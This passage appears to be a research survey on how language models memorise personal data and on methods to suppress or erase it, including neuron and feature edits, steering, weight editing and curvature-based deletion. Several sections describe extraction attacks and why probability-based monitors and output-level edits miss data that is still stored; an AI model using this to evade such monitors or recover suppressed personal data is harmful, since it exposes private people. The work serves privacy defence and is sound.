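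Any predictable token produces a high D, so a high D alone is not a sign of memorisation. Dai and colleagues therefore measured how much each quantity changed for texts they had trained a model on, and compared this with the change for texts they had left out. Suppose U falls from 6.0 to 5.6 for the training texts and from 6.0 to 5.4 for the others. The output step has become worse at both, but U has fallen by 0.2 less for the training texts, and that difference is specific to them.

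Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict a text word for word, raised both D and U more for the training texts than for the others, and the difference grew with repetition. Dai and colleagues also tested an attack that uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reconstructing a text it may have seen. This lowered U by as much as 0.83 in the later layers. With one version of the attack, U at the last layer fell by about 0.2 less for the training texts than for the others, while D showed no comparable difference. The attack had mostly changed what the model read out, rather than what it encoded. The researchers then swapped activations between the models before and after the attack, and found that the effect arose between layers 8 and 20 on one set of problems. On the other set, they could establish only that it arose after layer 8.

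A change in a model's output is therefore weak evidence of a change in the personal data it stores. Training that makes Hanneke's address less likely to appear could lower U and leave D almost unchanged. The study did not test this on personal data, and each group had only 16 or 32 texts.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Qwen2-7B for correct final answers to maths problems, without showing it the written solutions. The probability the model assigned to those solutions then barely indicated which problems had been in the training, with an AUROC of 0.49. After two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems, the AUROC was 0.91. Yet the rewarded model was 8 percentage points more accurate on the training problems than on the others, up from 1 point before training. A monitor that relies on the probability of a text would miss this kind of influence.

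### Why a trace does not show where text is stored

Probes do better on text that a model can recite. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports scores between 0.78 and 0.93 for separating memorised sequences from others in two small models. These scores are promising for a monitor, but most of its alarms could still be false because memorised personal data is rare. A score of 0.93 would allow a monitor to catch roughly 85% of memorised addresses while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. If one in 100 addresses that a model writes is memorised, then in 10,000 addresses the monitor would catch 85 of the 100 memorised ones and raise 1,485 false alarms.

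In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether such a probe works on a text it has never seen. They trained the probe on several passages that a model could recite, such as software licences, and on paraphrases that the model could not recite, then tested it on a passage they had left out. To allow for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a probe that distinguishes two sets of paraphrases from the first probe's accuracy. The remaining advantage averaged between 0.19 and 0.35 in three models, the largest with 7 billion weights.

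A model with random weights, which has memorised nothing, still showed an advantage of 0.19, compared with 0.32 after training. More than half of the average effect may therefore come from the texts and the model's architecture. The best evidence for a trace of memorisation is in the last layer, where the advantage disappeared in the random model but remained at 0.24 in the trained one.

Rupa and Andy then removed the direction that the probe relied on from the activations at one layer. The probe's advantage at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model kept reciting. The largest average effect was comparable to a token's probability falling from 0.90 to 0.80. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal. The probe had evidently found a signal that accompanies recitation but that the model hardly needs in order to recite.

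A probe that works on unfamiliar passages must detect something that memorised texts have in common, perhaps just the high probability the model assigns to the next word. If a software licence and Hanneke's address produce the same signal, that signal cannot be where the model stores her address. The residual stream also carries information forward, so a probe at layer 20 may detect something that layer 5 wrote.

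When Stoehr and colleagues adjusted only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, the model lost its memorised paragraphs at least as thoroughly as when they adjusted all the weights, with less damage to other text. Adjusting a random 0.1% did not have this effect. But activation patching identified different parts of the model than the gradients did, and changing a weight can disrupt recitation even if that weight doesn't store the text. To test whether a method locates stored text, researchers need models in which they already know which weights store it.

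## Suppressing personal data by changing neurons and features

Most attempts to remove personal data from a model don't test whether changing randomly chosen parts would work as well. Researchers take an email address or phone number that the model can reproduce, identify the parts that seem to contribute most to producing it, change those parts and count how often the data still comes out. The edit appears successful if the model stops reproducing the data and otherwise works as before. But a large enough change almost anywhere in a model will stop it reciting the data, so the result is hard to interpret without the random comparison.

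### Switching off neurons

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *DEPN*. They worked with BERT, an older language model that fills gaps in a sentence instead of continuing it. They trained it further on the Enron emails and chose 20 phone numbers that it had memorised.

They scored each neuron in the feed-forward blocks by how much it raised the probability of the private text. The gradient at a neuron's normal activation can mislead, because the output may hardly react to a small change and still collapse when the neuron is off. So they raised the activation from zero to its normal value β in 20 steps and added up the gradients along the way:

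score = (β / 20) × [ g(β/20) + g(2β/20) + … + g(β) ]

Here g(a) is the rate at which the log probability of the private text changes with the neuron's activation, measured at activation a. The score therefore approximates how far the log probability would fall if the neuron were turned off. For example, if a model gives Hanneke's address a probability of 0.18, and 0.05 with a neuron turned off, that neuron's score is about 1.3.

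Different phone numbers may depend on different neurons, so Wu and colleagues treated the scores from each sentence as votes. They then zeroed the activations of the 200 neurons with the most votes, out of nearly 37,000.

To measure leakage, they ranked each phone number by probability among all the numbers it could have been:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The edit lowered the average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, so an attacker would need about 60 times as many guesses. A BERT model that had never seen the Enron emails had an exposure of 1.58, so the edited model still ranked the true numbers about 300 times higher than that model did. The results for names are harder to use, because the paper reports scores of 1.21 and 1.15 on a scale that ends at 1.

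The cost to other text was small. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is hesitating between, rose from 3.07 to 3.11 on other Enron emails. It rose much more when the researchers tried to suppress more numbers, and the benefit almost disappeared:

| Phone numbers | Neurons switched off | Exposure before | Exposure after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.11 |
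| 100 | 500 | 12.46 | 10.47 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.32 | 8.03 | 3.81 |

Wu and colleagues also switched off 200 random neurons. This reduced exposure just over half as much as switching off neurons chosen by their scores, and it did not raise perplexity. Using the scores therefore helped, but much of the effect did not depend on which neurons were chosen.

The edit's effect also depended on the wording of the training text. In one test, the phone numbers had all followed the words "Contact me at", and exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 with that prompt. With "My phone number is", it fell only from 13.41 to 12.96. If the same happened with Hanneke's address, the edit might protect it from someone who quotes her concert notice but do almost nothing against someone who simply asks for it.

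### Features and connections in place of neurons

Switching off a neuron can damage abilities that don't involve phone numbers, because a neuron usually responds to several unrelated kinds of input. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by changing the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, both trained further on the Enron emails.

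To choose a layer, they first trained a probe on each one to tell texts that contain an email address from texts that don't, using about 42,000 texts. In Gemma, the probe for layer 9 was the most accurate at 94.7%, but even the least accurate reached 91.5%. These probes recognise email addresses in general, so high accuracy doesn't show whether the model has memorised one.

They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features at the chosen layer, using about a billion tokens of general text. It keeps the 512 strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising the use of many features. They then ran it on 1,538 Enron texts that contained email addresses, summed each feature's activation from the start of the address onwards, and treated the features with the highest totals as the ones tied to personal data.

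While the model writes, the autoencoder converts the activations at the latest token into features, the researchers' code changes some of them, and the autoencoder converts them back. The change can be to set the selected features to zero. It can also be to steer, which means adding a multiple of a fixed direction v to the features z:

z_new = z + α × v

The direction v points from texts without email addresses towards texts with them, so a negative α pushes the model away from writing an address. Frikha and colleagues took v either from the weights of a probe or from the difference between the two groups' average features.

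The test used 13,200 prompts, which combined 3,300 names with four phrasings such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". Without a defence, Gemma gave the right address for 5.15% of the prompts, or about 680. The table compares changes to the features with the same kind of change to the raw activations. The ability score is the average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics.

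| Change to Gemma 2 2B | Leaks, features | Ability, features | Leaks, raw activations | Ability, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52 | 5.15% | 58.77 |
| 1,000 set to zero | 0.03% | 58.25 | 2.83% | 58.07 |
| 2,000 set to zero | 0.01% | 58.05 | 0.01% | 55.40 |
| Steering with a probe on selected features, α = −300 | 0.00% | 58.19 | 0.03% | 58.07 |
| Steering by difference of averages, α = −200 | 0.00% | 56.60 | 0.00% | 57.25 |

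On Llama 2 7B, setting 2,000 features to zero lowered leakage from 2.92% to zero and the ability score from 65.77 to 64.60. Features have a clear advantage over raw activations when they are set to zero. With steering, the advantage is slight, and raw activations do better in the last row of the table.

These features probably represent email addresses in general, not any particular person's address. The tested addresses were not in the data used to select the features, yet the intervention still suppressed them. Selection also worked nearly as well with 1% of the data, which is about 15 texts. This helps a company that doesn't know whose addresses its model has memorised. But Hanneke's choir also has a public address for ticket orders, and the intervention would probably suppress that too. The ability tests would not reveal this loss, because none of their questions require the model to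 write an email address.

The same doubt applies to methods that cut connections. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They scored every connection in the model by its effect on the right answer, using pairs of sentences such as "The appellant was arrested in Berlin" and "The appellant was arrested in New York". They did this for names, locations and race, listed the highest-scoring 1% or 5% of connections for each, and cut those that appeared in all three lists.

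To measure leakage, the researchers had each model write 10,000 texts from an empty prompt. The cut reduced the share of the court cases' personal data that appeared in GPT-2 Medium's texts from 8.5% to 1.2%, while perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. Neuron editing, which Hughes and colleagues tested on the same models, reduced this share by only 1 to 3%. However, nobody prompted the models with a particular person's name, as someone looking for Hanneke would. The researchers also combined their cut with differentially private training. GPT-2 Large then leaked only about 1% of the personal data, but around 80% of the personal data it wrote was genuine, so an attacker could trust most of it.

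### Comparison with random changes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested whether removing a feature suppresses personal data because of what that feature represents. They trained three models with 8 or 9 billion weights on invented clinical notes, each ending with a patient's name, patient number, phone number and email address. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer (three per model) and type of data, they found the feature whose removal most lowered the probability of the right answer.

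Lee and colleagues then subtracted twice the feature's contribution from the activations, which reverses its sign. As a control, they changed the activations at the same tokens by the same amount in a random direction. In 17 of the 36 cases, subtracting the chosen feature lowered the log probability by at least 0.3, which would count as a success by the usual standard. They also required the right answer to fall in the model's ranking, and both effects to be at least five times as large as in the control. Only one case met all these criteria, or three when the required factor was two instead of five.

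At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, random pushes lowered the probability of patients' names more than the chosen feature did in all 50 test records. In three of the nine combinations of model and layer, the search picked the same feature for all four types of data. The case that passed, names at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, shows that selective intervention is possible. Accuracy in that case changed by at most one point on two sets of medical questions and one of general knowledge, whereas it fell by 12 to 34 points in two failed cases that Lee and colleagues checked in the same way.

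Their experiment shows that a fall in probability is poor evidence that anyone has found the right feature, and Frikha and colleagues report no comparison with random features. It does not refute their work, however, because they changed up to 5,000 features at once. The test records were also absent from the training data, so the models had not memorised them. The experiment therefore shows how pushing features affects text that looks like personal data, not whether it suppresses a stored record.

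Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, deliberately chose features at random. They asked Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 famous novels and steered it with 100 random combinations of feature, layer and strength. Sufficiently strong steering reduced how much of the true opening the model reproduced, whichever feature they used. In one case, steering with a feature for cats made the model answer a question about *Harry Potter* with remarks about the word "meow".

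This made the model less fluent. Its perplexity roughly doubled on average, and on a paraphrasing task its score for matching the reference sentences fell from 33.6 to 21.9 with a push at a late layer and to 13.9 with a push at an early one. Suri and colleagues recommend moderate pushes at late layers. They did not test personal data, which may be easier to disrupt than a novel because an email address is useless to most people once a single character is wrong.

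### Rewriting the response to memorised text

*Private Memorization Editing* uses the memorised text to calculate a change to the model's weights. Suppose a model outputs Hanneke's email address when given the 200 tokens that precede it in the old members' list. After the edit, the model should write "mail@domain.com" instead.

The procedure starts at the end of the model. Gradient descent finds a change to the final residual stream that makes the dummy address the most probable continuation. Call the changed stream x*. Each layer must then supply part of x*, and the researchers set its share by how far the stream at that layer, x_l, already points in the direction of the original final stream, x_L:

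share of layer l = (x_l · x_L) / ‖x_L‖², scaled so that all shares add up to 1

What remains is to change the weights. In each feed-forward block, the prompt produces a pattern of neuron activations, the key k, and the outgoing weights W turn it into an output, the value v₀ = Wk. The new value v* is the layer's share of x*. For a single memorised item, the change to the outgoing weights is

Δ = (v* − v₀) kᵀ (C + k kᵀ)⁻¹

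where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. For many items at once, k and v become matrices with one entry per item.

C is there to protect everything else the model has learned. If the edited layer receives k again, its output moves from v₀ towards v* by a fraction s / (1 + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k measures how unusual the key is compared with ordinary text. The output moves 90% of the way if s is 9, but only 20% if s is 0.25. A pattern that occurs only immediately before Hanneke's address is therefore easy to overwrite, while a pattern that occurs before every email address mostly stays as it was.

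*Private Memorization Editing* applied this to three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text that includes the Enron emails. Given the 200 preceding tokens, the largest model, GPT-J, reproduced 866 email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses before the edit and 2 after it. When prompted with only a person's name and a phrase such as "the email address of", it gave the correct email address 101 times before the edit and never after it. The edit did not cause any new leaks of real data.

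Accuracy on three common-sense tests stayed the same to two decimal places, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.88 to 10.89. Performance fell most on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where perplexity rose from 5.96 to 6.48 in one version. MEMIT, an earlier fact-editing method that inspired this one, suppressed nearly as much personal data but changed the model's ordinary writing more.

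These are the best results of any method here, and achieving them did not require finding where the addresses were stored. The edit changes nearly every layer. Each layer's share of the edit is based on the running total of the stream, so it reflects how far the answer has formed by that layer rather than what the layer contributed. The researchers defend this by citing earlier studies in which locating a fact did not help decide where to edit it. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the edited weights held the data.

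The researchers counted leaks using greedy decoding and left repeated sampling to future work. If the dummy merely became more probable than Hanneke's address, her address would count as removed, even though repeated sampling could still produce it. Some of GPT-J's correct Enron addresses may also have been guessed from the name, as Luo and colleagues found.

A later test gave less consistent results. In *Protecting the Privacy in Velvet with Model Editing*, Xompero, Ruzzetti and colleagues applied the same method to Velvet-2B, an Italian and English model, targeting email addresses from its Italian training text. They made a separate edit for each prompt length and tried three versions of C, estimated from Italian text, English text or both.

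| Prompt length | Leaks before | Leaks after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 75 | 7 to 9 |
| 100 tokens | 341 | 12 to 16 |
| 200 tokens | 31 | 16 to 17 |

Xompero and colleagues suggest that the edit for 200 tokens did worse because it used few addresses. That is not very convincing, since the edit for 50 tokens used only about twice as many and removed around 90% of the leaks. The choice of C mattered more for the model's other abilities. Accuracy at predicting the last word of Italian passages fell from 45.2% to 42.1% after the 100-token edit with English text alone, but did not fall with Italian or mixed text.

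All of this requires the training text. Hanneke can tell a company her address, but the company has to find the documents that contain it and check which of them the model completes. Bulk removal methods try to work without a list of such documents.

### Changing the weights or intervening at run time

*Private Memorization Editing* changes the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model gets the edited version. Frikha and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and add code that changes the activations while the model generates text. A company can switch off neurons either way, by setting their outgoing weights to zero once or by setting their activations to zero each time the model runs. Both have the same effect on the output.

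If a company offers its model only over the internet, a run-time intervention may be enough, because users can't reach the code. The company can also easily adjust or withdraw the intervention if it causes problems. But like an output filter, it does nothing once someone else has the weights and runs the model without it. An edit to the weights is harder to undo, although anyone who kept the old version still has the personal data, and further training can bring some suppressed data back.

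A run-time intervention can also fail to activate when it should. *Private Memorization Editing* uses another editing method, GRACE, for comparison. GRACE attaches a small memory to one layer and replaces that layer's output when a prompt matches a stored one. The table shows how many email addresses GPT-J leaked after each kind of edit. Both edits used prompts of 200 tokens.

| Tokens in the attacker's prompt | No edit | Edited weights | GRACE |
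|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 537 | 0 | 7 |
| 100 | 476 | 1 | 386 |
| 50 | 353 | 1 | 313 |

An attacker who left out the first half of the stored prompt recovered most of the addresses. Frikha and colleagues' intervention should be less vulnerable to this because it acts at every token, whatever the prompt.

### Flagging personal data in messages

At least one company uses explanation methods to handle personal data in a working product, though for a different task. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that Goodfire, a company that develops explanation methods, built for Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. The probes find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in customers' messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten can filter out this data before processing the messages further.

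A copy of Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the main model and processes each message. A sparse autoencoder turns the copy's activations at a middle layer into features, and a classifier uses these to label every token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the classifier only on invented messages. The classifier still worked well on real messages in English and Japanese, and missed less personal data than probes on the raw activations.

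The probe reached 96% on F1, a score that combines the share of personal data it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. When Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the data, the score was 51%. Large commercial models did about as well as the probe but cost 10 to 500 times as much. However, a smaller model that Goodfire had trained for the task found as many exact matches as the probe and more items at least in part. The main advantage of probes is that a company already running one can add others at almost no extra cost.

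If a choir member pastes Hanneke's address into a message, such a probe can flag it even if no model has seen it before. This keeps the address out of later processing and perhaps out of the training text of a future model. The probe does not show whether the main model has memorised her address from the concert notices, and it does not change that model's weights. The same kind of probe could check what a model writes, but it would flag the choir's public ticket address as well as Hanneke's private one.

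## Removing memorised text without a list of what to remove

Edits that target specific records can protect Hanneke once she has complained, but they can't protect people who don't know that a model has memorised their data. The alternative is to find something that memorised texts have in common inside the model and remove it from the weights, without needing to know whose data was memorised.

### Starting from known passages

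One way to look for a common property is to start with passages the model is known to recite. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask to mark a small set of weights for removal. The training favours weights that the model needs to recite the known passages and penalises weights that it also needs for ordinary text. The method then sets the marked weights to zero.

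In Pythia 6.9B, this took about four minutes and reduced the share of known passages that the model reproduced from 89.3% to 6.5%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. Without the penalty, the share fell to 3.2%, but perplexity rose to 29.4.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* reports a much worse result for BalancedSubnet on the same model, which still reproduced 86.7% of the passages after the edit. The two papers probably used different settings, so the method may need careful tuning. A company would also want the edit to suppress passages it doesn't know about, which BalancedSubnet does poorly.

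### Why memorised text looks flat on average

Goodfire, which built the probes for Rakuten, developed an edit that removes memorised text without learning from particular passages. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the weights that affect the loss on very few texts and deleted them.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. Training leaves a model near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where a small step has this effect:

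increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of step)²

A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 when the curvature is 100, but barely changes it when the curvature is 0.01.

The loss on a single memorised text curves sharply as the weights change. A model can predict Hanneke's nickname and four digits only because certain weights have particular values, and a small change to those weights makes the right digits much less probable. Predictions that rest on a general pattern are usually less affected by small changes.

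Averaging over many texts reverses this. Suppose that in one direction the loss on a concert notice with Hanneke's address has a curvature of 100, while the loss on 9,999 other texts has none. The average curvature is 0.01. Another direction helps the model make verbs agree with their subjects and has a curvature of 2 on half of the texts and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1. On average, the direction that matters for Hanneke's address is therefore a hundred times flatter than the one for grammar. Other memorised texts add little to its average, because each has high curvature in different directions.

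### The edit step by step

A matrix with a million weights has a trillion curvature values, one for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues therefore used K-FAC, a standard approximation that needs only two much smaller matrices. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At every token they recorded the activations a that enter the weight matrix W, and the gradient g, which shows how the loss reacts to each number that W puts out. They then averaged the products:

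A = average of a aᵀ

G = average of g gᵀ

Each of these matrices has eigenvectors, perpendicular directions that each have a number called an eigenvalue. A has eigenvectors v_j with eigenvalues μ_j, and a large μ_j means that activations are often strong along v_j. G has eigenvectors u_i with eigenvalues λ_i, and a large λ_i means that the loss changes a lot when the output moves along u_i.

A pair of directions, one from each set, gives a direction in which W itself can change, u_i v_jᵀ. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is g aᵀ, so the slope in that direction is (u_i · g)(v_j · a). The curvature is roughly the average square of this slope. K-FAC treats g and a as independent, which splits the average in two:

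average of (u_i · g)² × average of (v_j · a)² = λ_i μ_j

Merullo and colleagues call this product the curvature mass of the pair. It is large only if texts often activate v_j and the loss also depends on u_i.

The next step rewrites the weight matrix as a sum over all the pairs:

C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j, so that W = sum of C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

The edit ranks the pairs by curvature mass and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their masses add up to a chosen share ρ of the total. It sets C_ij to zero for the rest and converts the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

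Take a matrix with two directions on each side, where λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1). The total mass is 20.

| Pair | Curvature mass | Running share of total | Kept if ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, v₁ | 4 × 3 = 12 | 60% | Yes |
| u₁, v₂ | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% | Yes |
| u₂, v₁ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 95% | No |
| u₂, v₂ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 100% | No |

If C were 2, 1, 0.5 and 3 for these pairs, the edit would change the values to 2, 1, 0 and 0. It would delete the largest value, 3, because changing it has little effect on the loss on average.

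### How much recitation the edit removes

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They set ρ to 0.6 and edited only the incoming weights of the feed-forward blocks in layers 23, 24 and 25.

They collected 1,000 passages of training text in which the model could recite 48 tokens when given the preceding 64. They used half of these passages to choose the settings and train BalancedSubnet, and tested on the other half. A second test used 512 historical quotations, which neither method had used before. The model had to complete the last eight tokens of each quotation.

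For comparison, they tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a weight matrix into components and ranks them by size. Deleting the smallest components requires no text.

| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
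| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed text like its training passages but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit generalised much better to the quotations, which supports the idea that many memorised texts share a region of the curvature spectrum. After this edit, however, the model's output still matched at least three quarters of the original for 8.8% of the training passages and 23.8% of the quotations.

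Deleting small SVD components worked almost as well as the curvature edit, so much of the effect may come from removing weak parts of the matrices by any reasonable ranking, rather than from using curvature. The curvature edit had a clearer lead in the 1B version of the model, leaving 27.7% of the quotations against 39.6% for SVD. It also did better in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with random labels on 10% of the images. Both edits reduced the share of those images that the model gave their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit and only to 67.8% with SVD.

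The edited models failed in different ways. Given the opening words of *Harry Potter*, the model with the curvature edit placed Privet Drive in London and continued in the style of the book. The BalancedSubnet model often responded to memorised prompts by repeating the word "measure". Both models still reproduced a Bible verse about a pearl of great price.

### What the model loses

The curvature edit also damages abilities that a company would want to keep. The table shows what share of the model's original score remained on each kind of task.

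| Kind of task | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On trivia questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. The model could still use information in the prompt, but it had lost some of the facts it had memorised.

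The arithmetic errors were similarly specific. In one word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added these up to 220. Before the edit, it had given the same reasoning word for word and reached the correct total of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may depend on directions that little other text uses. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

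BalancedSubnet damaged these abilities less. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original model scored 67.5%, the BalancedSubnet model 61.0% and the model with the curvature edit 44.7%. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the scores were 80.7%, 77.9% and 59.8%. The curvature edit suppresses more unknown memorised text, but it also damages factual recall and arithmetic more, a difference that hardly shows in perplexity.

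Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It barely changed on questions about a country's largest city but fell by 78% on questions about who runs a given company. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, this pattern is expected from the averaging argument, because a fact that few texts use adds little to the average curvature.

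### Rare facts and personal data

Personal data often resembles a rare fact more than a long passage. Hanneke's address appears in only 30 documents, so the edit might suppress it as thoroughly as it suppressed the names of company heads. That would be good for her privacy, but the edit might also suppress the public fact that she directs the choir, which appears in the same concert notices. Curvature reflects how many texts depend on a direction, regardless of whether the information is private.

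Merullo and colleagues did not test personal data. Their closest printed example is a postal address in the Swedish city of Lund with a switchboard number, which the original model reproduced. After the curvature edit, the model produced "Box ID" and ended the text soon afterwards. After the SVD edit, it produced a garbled address that still contained the box number. This is encouraging for the curvature edit, but it is only one example, and the address belongs to an institution rather than a person.

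The recitation scores are also a poor guide to whether short strings have been suppressed. A 48-token passage counts as suppressed if the model gets one token wrong, even if an email address elsewhere in it comes out intact. After the curvature edit, the model's output still matched the original for 6.6 tokens on average, rising to 13.3 when the researchers perturbed the position of the prompts. Hanneke's address is six tokens long, so a match of either length could contain all of it. The tests used greedy decoding, so repeated sampling might recover more.

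The method still needs a partial list of memorised text for choosing its settings. Merullo and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.6 to 0.9 and combinations of up to three layers, and they needed known memorised passages to see which settings worked. A company would also need some examples, though far fewer than everything its model has memorised. If those examples were mostly web page footers and Bible verses, the best settings for them might not be the best for phone numbers.

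Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer on the research, calls the method "not yet mature" and suggests that future versions could base their settings on statistics of the text alone. It also proposes retraining the model after the edit to restore useful abilities such as arithmetic. This retraining would be risky for privacy, because Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring suppressed text back.

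*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* tests a related method on records of personal data. The method compares the model with one trained on the text less often, much as Morris and colleagues used a reference model to measure memorisation. It calculates a probe and a correction from the tokens where the two models differ. As the model generates text, the method applies the correction only where the probe's output exceeds a threshold.

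The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on records that appeared either three or eight times. With three copies, removal cut the share of records that the model reproduced in full from 77% to 1%, but its general usefulness score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. With eight copies, the share fell only from 100% to 84%. A more cautious version, which waits for two high readings in a row, preserved more of the model's usefulness but did not reduce the share reproduced with eight copies. Eight copies in a short additional training run may affect a model more than Hanneke's 30 among billions of documents, so the results don't apply directly to that case. But they suggest that bulk methods may fail on the records that a model has memorised best.

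### Follow-up work in 2026

K-FAC is an approximation, so the curvature results could depend on its errors. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated the curvature of each layer exactly, which is possible only in small models. They made an image classifier memorise 500 images of random noise with random labels, about 1% of its training set. When they kept only the roughly 45 directions of highest curvature in the first layer, the model classified real images almost as well as before but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. They found no such separation in the last layer.

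In another experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the real images a wrong label. Across the network as a whole, memorised labels separated from general knowledge when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, but this separation broke down when they included the mislabelled ones. This could mean that the text used to measure curvature in a language model should contain as little memorised text as possible. A random sample of the web contains many copies of the same licences and page footers, which the edit might then protect as if they were general knowledge.

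Bernstein and colleagues also used a simple mathematical model to show why useful information gets lost. If a feature is useful but weak, its direction mixes with the directions that hold noise, and no cut-off can remove the noise without removing the feature too. This plausibly explains what happened to the company heads, although the analysis concerns a linear model, not a language model.

Bernstein and colleagues could not use curvature to delete a single record cleanly either. They took one noise image, found the nine directions to which it was most sensitive and removed them. Accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. They conclude that this kind of edit is too coarse for unlearning, which has to remove specific information. A company could not use it to carry out Hanneke's request without affecting anything else.

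Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, use flat directions more selectively. They don't delete everything in them. Instead, they train the model to forget a given set of texts and allow the weights to change only along directions that are flat for ordinary text. If κ is the highest curvature among the allowed directions of a weight matrix and ΔW is the change to that matrix, the estimated damage to ordinary text is at most

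½ × κ × ‖ΔW‖²

On MUSE, a test of unlearning, the method substantially reduced memorisation of the chosen texts and kept most of the performance of a model retrained from scratch. However, it too needs a list of what to forget.

A company may be able to remove memorised text without looking inside the model. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted models with only the marker that starts a document, then trained each model further on the text it generated. In experiments with Pythia models, exact extraction of memorised text fell by more than 95%, and scores on standard tests stayed the same or improved. The probability of the true continuations also fell, so the models had not merely switched to a slightly more likely alternative.

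Alemohammad and colleagues had no list of texts to forget and were not trying to improve privacy. Their training may not suit every model, since it made Llama 3.2 1B considerably worse at writing code. A model's own output can also contain memorised personal data, as the first extraction study found with GPT-2, and further training might reinforce it. The result is still a useful baseline for judging whether the curvature edit is worth the work of analysing the weights and the loss of a third of the model's score on school maths problems.

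## Whether an edit erases the data or only hides it

Most of the edits described so far were judged by what the model wrote afterwards. If a model stops giving out Hanneke's address, the edit may have erased it, or the address may still be stored in the same weights as before while a change elsewhere stops the model from outputting it. In the second case, someone who has the weights may be able to recover the address, and a company that trains the model further could restore it by accident.

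### Telling erasure from suppression

An edit erases a piece of data if the edited model is no better at producing it than a model that never trained on it. It only suppresses the data if the model stops producing it in normal use but the weights still hold enough information to bring it back. Resurfacing is the return of suppressed data after further training or new prompts.

The definition of erasure has to include a comparison with a model that never saw the data, because such a model can still guess some addresses, such as jan.devries@koorutrecht.nl, though it would almost never produce Hanneke's.

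The surest way to get a model without Hanneke's data is to train a new one without the 30 documents. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes this as the gold standard, but also presents an attack that extracts the removed data when the old model is still available alongside the new one. If people have already downloaded the old model, even perfect erasure from its successor offers her limited protection.

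Asking the edited model for the address cannot separate the two outcomes, because the model stays silent in both. Further training can. Suppose a company edits 100 people's addresses out of a model and then trains it on the addresses of other people. The new text contains nothing about the original 100, so it cannot teach the model their addresses. The quantity of interest is

resurfaced share = share the edited model produces after further training − share a never-trained model produces after the same training

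If the test recovers 30 of the 100 addresses from the edited model and none from the comparison model, the edited model must still have held those 30. Recovering none from the edited model is consistent with erasure but doesn't prove it, since other training or prompts might have recovered some.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 post, reports retraining models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then testing them on the rest. No unlearning technique came close to halving the accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. The post concludes that current unlearning is much closer to teaching a model to refuse than to removing information.

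### Deleted facts that stayed readable

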